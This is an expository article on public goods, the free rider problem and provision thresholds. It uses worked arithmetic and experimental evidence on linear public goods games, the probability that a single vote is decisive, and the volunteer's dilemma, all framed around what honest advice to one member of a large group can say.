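# When one contribution is decisive: thresholds and honest advice in large commons

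## Why accurate advice to one member of a large group favours not contributing

A public good is a benefit that nobody can feasibly withhold from one member of a group once another member enjoys it. Street lighting, clean air and national defence are the usual examples. A commons is a resource that every member of a group may use, such as a pasture or the fish in a stretch of sea, and keeping it in good condition is a public good for its users. Both give rise to the free rider problem, in which each member benefits from what the others contribute or leave untouched, and so has a reason to leave the contributing and restraint to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* quotes David Hume, who observed around 1740 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, but a thousand cannot, because each looks for an excuse to leave the burden to the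 others.

When a member of a large group asks what their contribution would change, the accurate answer is often "almost nothing". If every member gets that answer and acts on it, the group goes without a good that all of them wanted. But the answer is wrong for some groups, and simple arithmetic can identify many of them.

### The linear public goods game

Suppose 100 people each have one unit of money, which they can either keep or put into a common pool. An organiser doubles whatever is in the pool and divides it equally among all 100, including those who put nothing in. Each contributed unit becomes two, and each person's share of that is 0.02. The contributor gives up 1 and gets back 0.02, a loss of 0.98.

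Everyone ends with 2 if all 100 members contribute, and with 1 if nobody does. If 99 contribute and one holds out, each of the 100 receives 1.98 from the pool, and the holdout, who also kept the original unit, ends with 2.98. Holding out is better by 0.98 whatever the other 99 do, so an adviser who cares only about the member's own earnings can advise against contributing without knowing anything about the others.

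Economists call this a linear public good, because the benefit rises by the same amount with every contribution. In the general form that Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues (2019), in *Public good provision by large groups*, use, with the letters changed here, a member who starts with $e_i$ and contributes $x_i$ earns

$$\pi_i = (e_i - x_i) + \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{n} x_j$$

where $n$ is the size of the group and $\alpha$ is what each member gets back from one contributed unit. There is a conflict between the member and the group whenever $\alpha$ lies between $1/n$ and 1. Above $1/n$, a contributed unit is worth more to the group than it costs. Below 1, it is worth less than it costs to the person who gives it. In the example $\alpha$ is 0.02 and $1/n$ is 0.01.

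Restraint in using a commons has the same structure. In the best-known version, from Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), a herder considers adding one more animal to a pasture open to all. The herder keeps all the proceeds, nearly +1, and bears only a fraction of the −1 in overgrazing damage that the herders share. With those figures the herders as a group roughly break even, so for ruin the damage has to exceed the gain. Suppose there are 100 herders and an animal worth 1 to its owner does damage worth 2. A herder who holds back gives up 1 and avoids 0.02 in personal damage, which is the same calculation as in the pool example.

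Gächter, Kölle and Quercia (2022), in *Preferences and perceptions in Provision and Maintenance public goods*, compared giving and taking versions of a game in the laboratory and online. In the giving version, each of four players had 20 tokens and could put them into a group project. In the taking version, all 80 tokens started in the project and each player could take out up to 20. A token in the project paid 0.4 to each player, and a token outside it paid 1 to its holder, so the games were identical for anyone who cared only about money. But in a replication with 704 Americans, people contributed 52% of their tokens in the giving version and left 39% in the project in the taking version. Anyone advising people on whether to hold back from taking should therefore be wary of forecasts based on experiments about giving.

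### The true statement and the recommendation

From here on, honest advice means a true account of what the actor's own choice changes, together with the recommendation that follows from the actor's own aims. An adviser can get the first part right and the second wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of decision theory, the rationality of a decision depends on the available actions, their possible outcomes and probabilities, and the agent's preferences or values. An adviser can report on the actions and outcomes, but the values have to come from the person who asked.

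In the game with 100 members, contributing one unit leaves the contributor a net 0.98 worse off and gives the other 99 members 0.02 each, or 1.98 in total. Someone who gives no weight to the others' gains should keep the unit. Someone who values a stranger's gain half as much as their own should contribute, since half of 1.98 is 0.99. An adviser should therefore tell both people the same facts about the payoffs but give them opposite recommendations.

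The phrase "your contribution changes almost nothing" is also ambiguous. It is true of what the contributor gets back and of what any other single member gets, but false of the group's total benefit, which is twice the cost of the contribution. An adviser who moves without noticing from saying it about the contributor's return to saying it about the total is no longer giving honest advice, even if every number is right.

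### Olson's argument about group size

The economist Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, turned Hume's remark into a theory. He argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act together to further a common interest, even if they all agree on the goal, unless somebody coerces them or offers each of them a separate reward for taking part. Social scientists had generally assumed that they would. As evidence, Olson noted that no major state in modern times has funded itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can appeal to patriotism and provide law and order.

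A member gains from providing the good alone if that member's share of the group's benefit exceeds the whole cost. Suppose the good is worth 1,000 to the group and costs 50. Among ten equal members each share is 100, so any one of them would gain by paying for it alone. Among 100 members each share is 10, so nobody would gain by paying alone, but six of them could split the cost and come out ahead. Among 1,000 members each share is 1, and it takes 51 of them. Olson added that the costs of organising rise with the size of the group, since somebody has to find the willing members, bargain with them and run whatever they set up.

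Olson distinguished three types of group. In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough to provide the good alone. In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the members are few enough to notice whether any one of them is helping, and the good may or may not appear. In a large group, which Olson called latent, no single member's contribution noticeably affects anyone else, so nobody reacts to it and nobody has an incentive to make it.

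The argument is weaker for goods that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, such as a lighthouse. The figures above hold the total benefit at 1,000 and divide it among more and more members, which suits a good that people use up, like the extra profit from a cartel's higher price. Hovi (1986), in *Binary Games as Models of Public Goods Provision*, credits Chamberlin with the objection that when a good is not used up, each member enjoys all of it, so the reward for being the first to contribute stays the same however many others there are. If the good is worth 100 to each member and costs 50, a single member of a group of 1,000 still gains by paying for it, though each would prefer somebody else to pay. Group size alone therefore does not determine the advice. Even in Gächter and colleagues' groups of only four, members earned most by keeping every token.

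*Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (Esteban and Ray, 2001) models groups that lobby against one another for a prize. If the burden on each member rises at least as steeply as the square of their effort, larger groups are more effective, even when members must divide the prize. This result depends on small efforts being only a slight burden, so it does not apply to the linear game, where the first unit contributed is as much of a burden as the last.

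Weimann and colleagues linked laboratories at four German universities and had eight groups of about 100 students play the linear game for ten rounds, with $\alpha$ at 0.02 as in the example above. On average the students contributed 32.1% of their money in the first round, 3.7% in the tenth and 13.4% overall. With $\alpha$ at 0.04 the overall figure was 22.8%, which did not differ significantly from the 26.9% they found in groups of eight with $\alpha$ at 0.25. They conclude that Olson was wrong about large groups. The results do contradict Olson's claim if it is read as a forecast that nobody will contribute. But with $\alpha$ at 0.02, contributions had nearly vanished by the tenth round, and each unit that a student gave still cost that student 0.98. The experiment is evidence about how many others an actor can expect to contribute, and in a linear game that number does not change what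 the actor gains or loses by contributing.

### When a threshold makes one contribution decisive

In a footnote, Olson considered a possible solution. An organisation could ask all its members for pledges and drop the project unless nearly all of them agreed. Olson replied that a member would still have no reason to pledge unless the rule required unanimity or that one pledge would be decisive for some other reason. Olson set this exception aside, arguing that every member would then hold out for a bribe. The exception deserves more attention, because any good with a threshold can make one member's contribution decisive.

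A threshold, or provision point, is the number of contributions below which the group gets nothing. In the simplest case, a group has $n$ members, at least $k$ of whom must contribute to produce a good that gives every member a benefit $b$. Each contributor bears a cost $c$, smaller than $b$, whether or not the group succeeds, and contributions beyond $k$ add nothing.

Hovi takes the example of a committee vote from Taylor and Ward. Two members are certain to attend and vote against a proposal, and a tie defeats it. Five members support it but find attending a nuisance. The proposal passes if at least three of the five attend, so $n = 5$ and $k = 3$. Suppose each supporter values passing the proposal at 10 and avoiding the trip at 4.

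| Other supporters who attend | Payoff from attending | Payoff from staying at home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0 | stay at home |
| 1 | −4 | 0 | stay at home |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | attend |
| 3 | 6 | 10 | stay at home |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | stay at home |

If no other supporter attends, or only one does, the proposal fails whatever this member does, and the trip is wasted. If three or four others attend, it passes anyway, and a member who stays at home is free riding. The member's choice settles the vote only when exactly two others ($k - 1$) attend. The member is then pivotal, or decisive, and attending at a cost of 4 brings a benefit of 10 to the member and 50 to the five supporters together.

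"Your attendance changes nothing" is true in four rows of the table, for two opposite reasons, and badly wrong in the other. The adviser could ignore the other members in the linear game, but here the advice depends entirely on how many of them will act, which the adviser seldom knows and usually has to replace with a probability. More than one result is also possible, depending on what the supporters expect of each other. If each expects the others to stay at home, nobody goes, but if exactly three expect each other to go, all three have reason to.

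Even a pivotal member loses by contributing if $b$ is smaller than $c$. Hovi notes that this can happen with goods that users divide among themselves, such as a fish stock. A boat owner who holds back might save the stock and still lose more than they gain, because so many others share the catch.

### Telling a smooth good from a lumpy one

A smooth good grows a little with every contribution. A lumpy good comes in large steps, like a bridge, which is of no use until it reaches the far bank. To tell which kind a case involves, an adviser can imagine the contributions arriving one at a time and write down what the group has after each. Steady growth means the linear game is a fair model, while a long flat stretch followed by a jump means there is a threshold. In a common intermediate case, the good grows quickly with early contributions and then levels off. According to *Group size effect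 on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas II. Curvilinear effect* (2015), most real public goods follow this pattern, so the same contribution can be worth making when few others have contributed and pointless when many have. The actor's decision therefore depends on how much one more contribution would add at the group's current level.

In an experiment reported in *CO2 Emission Reduction*, Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues used participants' contributions to buy carbon dioxide emission certificates from the European Union's trading system and withdraw them. This is a smooth case because, at a given price, each euro removes the same quantity of permitted emissions however much the others give, and no total has to be reached first. (Whether the climate responds as smoothly is a separate question.) An adviser could truthfully tell each participant that the personal return was close to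 zero. Participants gave anyway, and after the first rounds their contributions did not decline as they do in the abstract game, which makes sense if they wanted less carbon dioxide in the air rather than a return for themselves.

Fisheries and lakes are often lumpy. Hovi quotes Taylor and Ward's observation that users can normally exploit such systems up to some critical level without much harm, but that beyond it their value falls catastrophically. One boat that stays in harbour changes little if the fleet is fishing far below that level, or so far above it that the stock will collapse regardless. Close to the critical level, one boat may determine whether there is a fishery next year. Hovi adds that lumpiness is a matter of degree. An adviser who divides the total damage by the number of boats will miss a real threshold, and one who assumes that any "tipping point" is sharp may think one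 boat's contribution is decisive when the decline is in fact spread over hundreds of boats.

### What an adviser has to settle

Once the shape of the good is clear, these questions remain, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. How likely is it that this one contribution decides the outcome?
2. Would a single contributor be enough?
3. If the group needs several, what can each of them expect the others to do?
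4. Can the group name the people who must contribute?
5. Do contributors get their money back if the group falls short, or can they pledge on condition that others do the same?
6. Do the members act all at once or in turn, and can anyone commit early?
7. Does anybody know where the threshold lies?
8. Can one actor act for the whole group?
9. Will one actor's restraint bring others along, or will they simply do what that actor refrains from doing?
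10. If the actor is one of the few companies that lead AI development, do the answers make its restraint decisive?
11. What can an honest adviser then say, and does it matter if the adviser is an AI system that talks to many members of the group?

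## Estimating the chance that one contribution decides the outcome

With five supporters and a threshold of three, an adviser can list every case in a short table. An election with a million voters has too many cases to list, so the adviser needs to estimate the probability of the one case in which a vote matters. Researchers have argued about that probability since the 1950s, and their methods also work for other thresholds. Kalandrakis (2005), in *On Participation Games with Complete Information*, notes that an election in which one of the two candidates has no supporters is a public good with a threshold, since the other candidate's supporters only need a fixed number of votes.

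### The paradox of voting

The economist Anthony Downs argued in 1957 that a self-interested citizen weighs the cost of voting against the benefit of the better candidate winning, multiplied by the chance that one vote brings that about. The political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook wrote this as a formula in 1968. Apart from a term they added for the satisfaction of voting itself, the expected gain is

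$$p\,b - c$$

where $p$ is the chance of being decisive, $b$ the benefit to the voter and $c$ the cost. A vote is decisive if it breaks a tie or creates one. If a coin toss settles ties, such a vote turns a coin toss into a win, or a loss into a coin toss, so it is worth only half of $b$. The election examples below include that half.

Suppose the better candidate is worth 500 dollars to a citizen, and voting takes 10 dollars' worth of time. Voting then pays only if $p$ is above 1 in 25. Every sensible method gives a far lower figure for a large electorate, so a self-interested citizen should stay at home. The paradox of voting is that millions of people vote anyway. Someone who enjoys voting, or thinks it a duty, has a reason to vote that does not depend on $p$, but a citizen who asks what the vote will change still needs an estimate of $p$.

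### Two ways to calculate the chance of a tie

Take two candidates, A and B, and a million other voters. One more vote is decisive if exactly 500,000 of them choose each candidate.

The older method treats every voter as an independent coin toss. If the coin is fair, the chance of a tie is

$$p = \binom{n}{n/2}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{n} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}$$

which is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250, when $n$ is a million. That is surprisingly high. But if each voter has a 51% chance of choosing A, the result has to be multiplied by $(4 \times 0.51 \times 0.49)^{500{,}000}$, and it drops to about 1 in $10^{90}$. The reason is that a million independent tosses almost always land very close to their average. The standard deviation of A's share is only 0.05 percentage points, so a tie is 20 standard deviations away from 51%.

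The newer method starts from the fact that nobody knows the split in advance. Let $s$ be the true chance that a voter chooses A, and let the density $f(s)$ describe how likely the adviser thinks each value of $s$ is. Averaging the chance of a tie over all these values gives

$$p = \int_0^1 \binom{n}{n/2} s^{n/2}(1-s)^{n/2} f(s)\,ds \approx \frac{f(\tfrac{1}{2})}{n}$$

Good and Mayer worked out a version of this in 1975, and Chamberlain and Rothschild another in 1981. If the adviser thinks every split between 45% and 55% is equally likely, $f$ is 1 divided by 0.10, or 10, and $p$ is 10 in a million, or 1 in 100,000. Counting gives the same answer, because A could get any total from 450,000 to 550,000 votes, all about equally likely, and only one of those totals is a tie.

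The two methods are consistent. A tie has a non-negligible chance only if $s$ lies in a range about an eighth of a percentage point wide around 50%. In this example, the chance that $s$ lies in that range is about 1.25%, and if it does, the chance of a tie is about 0.08%. Multiplying the two gives 1 in 100,000 again.

| What the adviser believes about A's support | Chance that a million votes tie |
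|---|---|
| Exactly 50%, independent votes | 1 in 1,250 |
| Exactly 51%, independent votes | 1 in $10^{90}$ |
| Anywhere from 45% to 55%, equally likely | 1 in 100,000 |
| Around 51%, with a standard error of 2 points | 1 in 57,000 |
| Around 60%, with a standard error of 2 points | 1 in 13 billion |

The last two rows use a bell curve. The figure for 60% depends heavily on how quickly the curve's tail thins out, so an adviser should trust only the broad conclusion that one vote in a lopsided race has a negligible chance of deciding it.

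### Why the uncertain forecast is the better guide

In a 2011 book, the philosopher Jason Brennan used the coin-toss method to estimate the expected benefit of one vote. He assumed 122,293,322 voters (the turnout of the 2004 US presidential election), a 50.5% chance that each would support the better candidate, and a public benefit of 33 billion dollars if that candidate won. The result was about $10^{-2650}$ dollars. Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, calculated that under the same assumptions the trailing candidate, one point behind in the polls, would have a chance of winning or tying below 1 in $10^{2652}$. Even with only 500,000 voters, the chance would be below one in a trillion. But in the five rounds of US Senate elections from 2010 to 2018, Barnett found twelve races in which the candidate ahead in the polling average lost.

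Ord's *Casting the Decisive Vote* (2023) adds a real near-tie from 1985, when control of the upper house in the Australian state of Victoria, with 2,461,708 voters, depended on a single vote in one district. One case cannot establish the value of $p$, but it is enough to discredit a method that implies such an event is almost impossible in the lifetime of the universe.

The error is to treat a forecast as a known fact. Ord points out that Brennan in effect assumed a close race that was not tied, and then concluded that a tie was very unlikely. Advisers can make the same mistake outside elections. If a project needs 500 contributors and 510 people have said they will take part, an adviser can't be sure that the next person's help is unnecessary, because some of the 510 may not turn up.

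Ord also gives a minimum for $p$ that requires very little information. Suppose the forecast of A's vote has a single peak, with totals becoming less likely on either side of it. The peak cannot be on both sides of the tie, so on at least one side the totals get steadily likelier as they approach the tie. The tie must then be at least as likely as the average total on that side. There are about $n/2$ totals on each side, and together those on the peakless side are at least as likely as a win for the underdog. Writing $p_u$ for the underdog's chance of winning,

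$$p \geq \frac{2p_u}{n}$$

With a million voters, Ord's minimum for $p$ is 1 in a million if the race is even, 1 in 5 million if the underdog has a 10% chance, and 1 in 50 million if the underdog has a 1% chance. Barnett gets a minimum five times as high by also assuming that if the leader falls short of a majority, there is at least an even chance that the gap is within ten points. The gap was that small in eleven of the twelve Senate upsets. Both minimums are cautious. In the fourth row of the table, where the underdog has a 31% chance, Ord's minimum is about 1 in 1.6 million and Barnett's is about 1 in 320,000, while the full calculation gives 1 in 57,000.

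The minimum is a useful check on advice. An adviser who thinks the underdog has a 10% chance of winning, but tells a voter that one vote has no chance of mattering, is inconsistent unless there is reason to think the forecast has two peaks.

### Estimates for US presidential elections

A US presidential candidate wins with a majority of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives all of its electoral votes to the candidate who comes first there. So one vote decides the election only if the voter's state is necessary for victory and the count in that state is otherwise tied. To illustrate with invented figures, if a state with 2 million voters has a 2% chance of being necessary, and its split in that event is equally likely to be anything from 45% to 55%, then the chance of a tie in that event is about 1 in 200,000. The chance that one vote decides the election is therefore 0.02 times 1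 in 200,000, or about 1 in 10 million.

Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, did this calculation with state forecasts a week before the 2008 election. A vote was most likely to matter in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, where the chance was about 1 in 10 million. The national average was 1 in 60 million, somewhat above 1 divided by the number of voters. *If you care about social impact, why is voting important?*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says the chance is usually between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1 million for competitive districts in competitive elections.

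An average chance of being decisive doesn't help a voter in a safe state. Gelman (2024) says in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* that with 15 to 20 million Californians voting, the chance of a tie there is "much much less than 1 in 20 million". This is consistent with Ord's minimum, because the underdog's chance of winning California is tiny too.

No presidential election has been decided by one vote, so these probabilities cannot come from counting past cases. Gelman, King and Boscardin (1998), in *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred*, argue that forecasting models can still use past data to estimate them. Barnett describes a cruder approach that counts near misses, treating each past election with a margin of under 100 votes as a hundredth of a decisive vote. An adviser with records of past appeals or membership drives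 can similarly count how many ended just above or just below the target.

### Counting the benefits to everyone

None of these estimates rescues the self-interested voter. With $p$ at 1 in 100,000 and a personal benefit of 500 dollars, the expected return is a quarter of a cent. But the answer changes for someone who cares about everyone the election affects. Derek Parfit sketched this argument in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan developed it in 2007. If the better candidate brings an average benefit of $b$ to each of $n$ people, one vote has an expected benefit to the public of

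$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times \frac{f(\tfrac{1}{2})}{n} \times n\,b = \tfrac{1}{2}\,f(\tfrac{1}{2})\,b$$

The size of the electorate cancels out of the expected benefit, because a tenfold increase in the number of voters makes a decisive vote ten times less likely but means ten times as many people gain if it happens. With $f$ at 10 and $b$ at 500 dollars, one vote has an expected benefit of 2,500 dollars in both a town of 10,000 people and a country of 100 million.

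Barnett derives two conditions from this that together are enough to make voting worthwhile for someone who weighs everyone's interests equally. The average benefit per citizen must be more than twice the cost of voting, and $p$ must be at least 1 divided by the number of citizens. For the first condition, the US government raises about 10,000 dollars per citizen a year in taxes, so a candidate who would spend it 5% more efficiently is worth 500 dollars a year to each citizen. Applying the second condition to Brennan's own example raises the value of a vote from practically nothing to at least 134.92 dollars.

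In the linear game with 100 players, a contribution was worth making only for someone who valued a stranger's gain at least about half as much as their own. The threshold is far lower in a close election. With the figures above, voting costs 10 dollars and has an expected public benefit of 2,500 dollars, so it is worthwhile for anyone who values a stranger's gain at least 1/250 as much as their own.

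### Disputes about the probability

Brennan has not accepted the higher estimates. In *On the Probability of Being Decisive* (2012), he called Gelman overconfident about a question on which experts disagree. In *It's EA to Say Voting Is EA Even Though It Isn't EA* (2020), he complained that effective altruists, who try to do the most good they can, favor the estimate by Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan even though most models give a very low chance. But the number of models giving a low chance is weak evidence if they rely on the same coin-toss assumption, which fits real elections badly.

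Liron and Enoch (2023), in *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker Than It May Seem*, make a better objection. They agree that the coin-toss method is wrong, but doubt that forecasts always have a single peak. Suppose A is polling at 52%, but the pollsters may have missed a group of voters that is hard to reach. A will get about 48% if they did and about 52% if they didn't, so a tie is less likely than either result. The same can happen if a late terrorist attack might swing 4% of voters, or if 4% will vote as a guru tells them. Liron and Enoch show that such polling errors occur, citing the 2016 US polls that included too few white voters without college degrees, but they offer no evidence of how common such errors are.

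How much a second peak matters depends on how wide the peaks are. Suppose a million people vote, and the forecast for one side's share has equal peaks at 48% and 52%. If each peak has a standard deviation of half a point, the chance of a tie is about 1 in 37 million, far below Ord's minimum for an even race. With a standard deviation of one point, the peaks overlap and the chance is about 1 in 185,000. Polls are seldom accurate to half a point, so there are probably only a few large elections in which the objection weakens the case for voting. It is more serious in small, organised groups, where a union or trade association may bring in its members all at once or not at all.

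One vote can still decide a close election that goes to a recount, because the recount only spreads the vote's effect over more possible totals. Some people object that officials will order a recount whenever the margin is small, so no single vote can matter. A comment on Gelman's post recalled Minnesota's 2008 Senate race, in which the first count put one candidate 215 votes ahead and the recount put the other 225 ahead. Suppose a candidate's chance of eventually winning rises evenly from 0 to 1 as the first count goes from 1,000 votes behind to 1,000 ahead. That range covers about 1,000 possible totals, and at each of them one more vote adds 1/2,000 to the chance of winning. Over the whole range, the vote's chance of changing the winner is half the probability of a single total, the same as for a tie settled by a coin toss.

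Another view is that a chance as small as 1 in 100 million should count as zero. Parfit, whom Barnett quotes, replied with the example of a nuclear reactor with many parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing catastrophically. If the engineers ignore chances that small, there will soon be a disaster. This reply is strong when many people face the same small chance many times, but weaker for someone deciding about a single vote, who may reasonably be uneasy about making a sure sacrifice for a benefit that will almost certainly never come.

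### Disputes about the benefit and the cost

The weakest number in the altruistic calculation is usually $b$. Brennan objects in the 2020 post that people often assign a subjective value to the difference between two candidates, though they would want careful evidence before giving money to a charity. Voters may also be wrong about which candidate is better, as Brennan and Freiman stress in *Why Swing-State Voting Is Not Effective Altruism*. If a mistaken choice does as much harm as a correct one does good, a voter who is right with probability $q$ has to multiply the expected benefit by $2q - 1$. This reduces the 2,500 dollars to 500 when $q$ is 60%, to 50 when it is 51%, and to zero when it is 50%.

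Freiman argues in *A Quick Argument Against Voting* that most people would do more good by giving the time they spend on politics to private altruism. On this view, $c$ should include the value of the best other use of that time. If it takes 20 hours of reading to become 60% confident, and the citizen could have earned 30 dollars an hour and given it away, the charity loses 600 dollars for an expected public benefit of 500 dollars. Someone who is already well informed only has to make the trip to the polling station. So an adviser needs to ask what the person already knows, as well as how close the race is.

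### Applying the method to other thresholds

Suppose a group has 1,000 members, and a project that needs 400 contributors would be worth 50 to each member. Contributing costs 10. From past projects, the adviser thinks the number of other members who contribute is equally likely to be anything from 300 to 500. A contribution is decisive only if exactly 399 others contribute, which has a chance of about 1 in 200. No coin toss is involved, so a decisive contribution brings the full benefit. The member's own expected gain is 0.25, well below the cost, but the group's expected gain is 50,000 divided by 200, or 250. A member who values a stranger's gain at least 4% as much as their own should contribute.

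An adviser who can't say how the others' contributions are likely to be distributed can still use Ord's minimum. Suppose the adviser gives the project a 20% chance of succeeding without this member. The member's chance of being decisive is lowest if that 20% is spread evenly over the 600 totals at which the project succeeds, so it is at least 1 in 3,000. At that chance, the group's expected gain is nearly 17, still more than the cost. As with elections, the minimum fails if the forecast has two peaks.

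The adviser also has to consider that other members may be making the same calculation. Nöldeke and Peña (2015) prove in *The symmetric equilibria of symmetric voter participation games with complete information* that if two equally large teams compete and everyone votes with the same fixed probability between 0 and 1, the chance that any one vote is decisive falls towards zero as the teams grow.

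### What voters do when they hear that a race is close

If people voted in order to be decisive, news of a close race should increase turnout. Enos and Fowler (2014) tested this in *Pivotality and Turnout* after an election for a major office ended in an exact tie. In a large field experiment, they told some citizens that the upcoming election would be close, but this had little effect on turnout.

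Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *One in a Million*, also measured beliefs. During the 2010 elections for US state governors, they asked voters how close they expected the race to be, showed them polls indicating either a close race or a comfortable win, and then asked again. Voters shifted their beliefs toward the polls, though they overestimated the chance of a very close result. Their turnout did not change. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between what the polls showed and whether people voted. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on assumptions about how much the polls changed beliefs.

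A later experiment, reported by Biggers, Hendry and Huber in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, points the other way. They criticise some of the earlier experiments for comparing a message about closeness with a message about something else, since any difference in turnout might then come from the wording rather than from beliefs about the race. Messages about the material consequences of local elections also appeared to raise turnout when Huber, Gerber and colleagues (2022) tested them.

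The results that show no effect are weaker evidence against the formula than they seem. If $p$ rises from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million, a self-interested voter with 500 dollars at stake still expects to gain less than a tenth of a cent. For someone who counts the same benefit to each of 100 million people, the expected value rises from 2,500 dollars to 25,000, but voting was already worthwhile at the lower figure. Accurate news about closeness should therefore change few decisions by either kind of voter. The results do count against the idea that people vote because they wrongly believe their vote is likely to be decisive, since changing that belief should then have changed their turnout.

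An adviser forecasting what other members will do should therefore not assume that they will rush to contribute as the total nears the threshold. The experiments also give some evidence that a truthful figure for $p$ will not put people off, at least for voting, where many people seem to have other reasons for taking part.

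## When one contributor is enough

Some goods need only one contributor. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, give the example of a broken traffic signal on a busy road. One phone call to the authorities is enough to get it repaired. Every passing driver would benefit, but each would rather somebody else made the call. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation as a game in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. The good in this game has a threshold of $k = 1$, so a member is decisive only if nobody else acts.

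Suppose each driver gains 10 from the repair and loses 2 in time and trouble by calling. A self-interested driver should call if the chance that nobody else will is above 2/10, or 20%. That chance depends on the other drivers, who each face the same choice.

### The equilibrium

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no actor can gain by changing only their own choice. The volunteer's dilemma has $n$ equilibria in which exactly one member acts. That member would lose $b - c$ by stopping, and anyone who joined in would waste $c$. But strangers who cannot talk to each other have no way to decide who should act. Game theorists therefore usually look at the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which every member acts with the same probability.

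To find it, let $q$ be the probability that a member abstains.

1. A member who acts gets $b - c$ for certain.
2. A member who abstains gets $b$ unless all $n-1$ others abstain too, which is worth $b(1 - q^{n-1})$ on average.
3. Members will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are worth the same. Setting them equal gives $q^{n-1} = c/b$.

So each member abstains with probability

$$q = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}$$

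and the probability that nobody acts is

$$q^{n} = \left(\frac{c}{b}\right)^{\frac{n}{n-1}}$$

With the drivers' figures, $c/b$ is 0.2.

| Group size | Chance that a given member acts | Average number who act | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.61 | 19.7% |

As the group grows, the chance of failure approaches 20%. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (Archetti, 2009) applies the same formula to animals that spot a predator and can give a risky alarm call. If the harm from calling is 30% of the damage the call prevents, the chance that no animal calls is 9% in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of 50.

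### Why more potential helpers can mean less help

Each member predictably does less in a larger group. The group as a whole also does worse, which is stranger because it has more people who could help.

By step 3, members are indifferent only if the chance that all the others abstain is exactly 20%, however many others there are. The group fails when everyone abstains, so the chance of failure is 20% multiplied by $q$, the chance that the remaining member abstains too. In a pair, $q$ is 20%, which gives 4%, and in a group of 100, $q$ is 98%, which gives nearly 20%.

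The third column of the table shows that about 1.6 people act on average at every group size. Each person in a pair is fairly likely to act, but each person in a group of 100 acts very rarely, so the number who act in the larger group varies more and is more often zero.

Psychologists had studied a similar pattern since the 1960s called diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels less obliged to help when others are present. The best-known case is the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese, which almost 40 neighbours reportedly watched without calling the police. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, notes that later researchers found no evidence of so many inactive witnesses. In a 1968 experiment, John Darley and Bibb Latané had an assistant fake a seizure, and people were less likely to report it when they believed there were more bystanders. But each group contained only one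 real participant, so the experiment could not show whether a victim is less likely to get help from a larger crowd.

### What people do in experiments

Most experiments confirm at least part of the prediction about individuals, but not the one about groups. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, had people play 20 rounds in groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 or 12. Members of larger groups volunteered less often, as predicted. But larger groups more often had at least one volunteer, the opposite of what the formula implies.

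In these games, volunteering cost a quarter of the benefit it secured. *Application*, a re-analysis of the data, fits a model in which players make some random errors. It estimates that people volunteered 67% of the time in pairs and 20% of the time in groups of 12, compared with equilibrium rates of 75% and 12%. At the estimated rate, a group of 12 has a 7% chance of getting no volunteer, compared with 22% at equilibrium.

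Kopányi-Peuker tested much larger groups by linking laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia. The 648 participants each played once. Everyone in a group received 10 euros if at least one member volunteered, and volunteering cost 5 euros in some groups and 8 in others.

| Group size | Volunteered at cost 5 | Equilibrium | Volunteered at cost 8 | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 29% | 20% | 11% |
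| 15 | 20% | 4.8% | 11% | 1.6% |
| 39 | 23% | 1.8% | 23% | 0.6% |
| About 100 | 21% | 0.7% | 18% | 0.2% |

Only 67% of the groups of three had a volunteer at the lower cost, and only 41% did at the higher cost. Every group of 15 or more had at least one. There was only one group of 39 and one of about 100 at each cost, but around a fifth of members volunteered, and at that rate a group that large is practically certain to succeed.

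In the largest group at the lower cost, the problem was waste, because about 22 people each paid 5 euros for something one of them could have bought for everyone. Even so, the group earned 90% of what it would have earned with exactly one volunteer, and 1.78 times what it could expect in the symmetric equilibrium.

The largest test was run on a German online labour market. Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025), in *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, hired people to rate 30 forum comments, partly for hate speech. They then asked each team for a volunteer to rate another 30. If at least one member agreed, everyone on the team received a 0.90-euro bonus. Teams had 3, 30 or 300 members, and 2,142 workers finished the study, including those in two comparison groups.

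Between 51% and 55% volunteered at every team size. At that rate, more than 150 members of a team of 300 would do a job that needed only one. About 93% of the workers could recall their team's size afterwards, so they had not overlooked it. They also responded to incentives. In the comparison groups, where each worker's pay depended only on that worker's own choice, 68.4% agreed to continue for the bonus and 27.1% for nothing. An earlier version of the study, *Volunteering at the Workplace under Incomplete Information* (Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter, 2020), covered almost 2,800 workers and included teams whose members knew only a range for the size, such as 200 to 400. Knowing only a range made no significant difference either.

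### Why large groups get more volunteers than predicted

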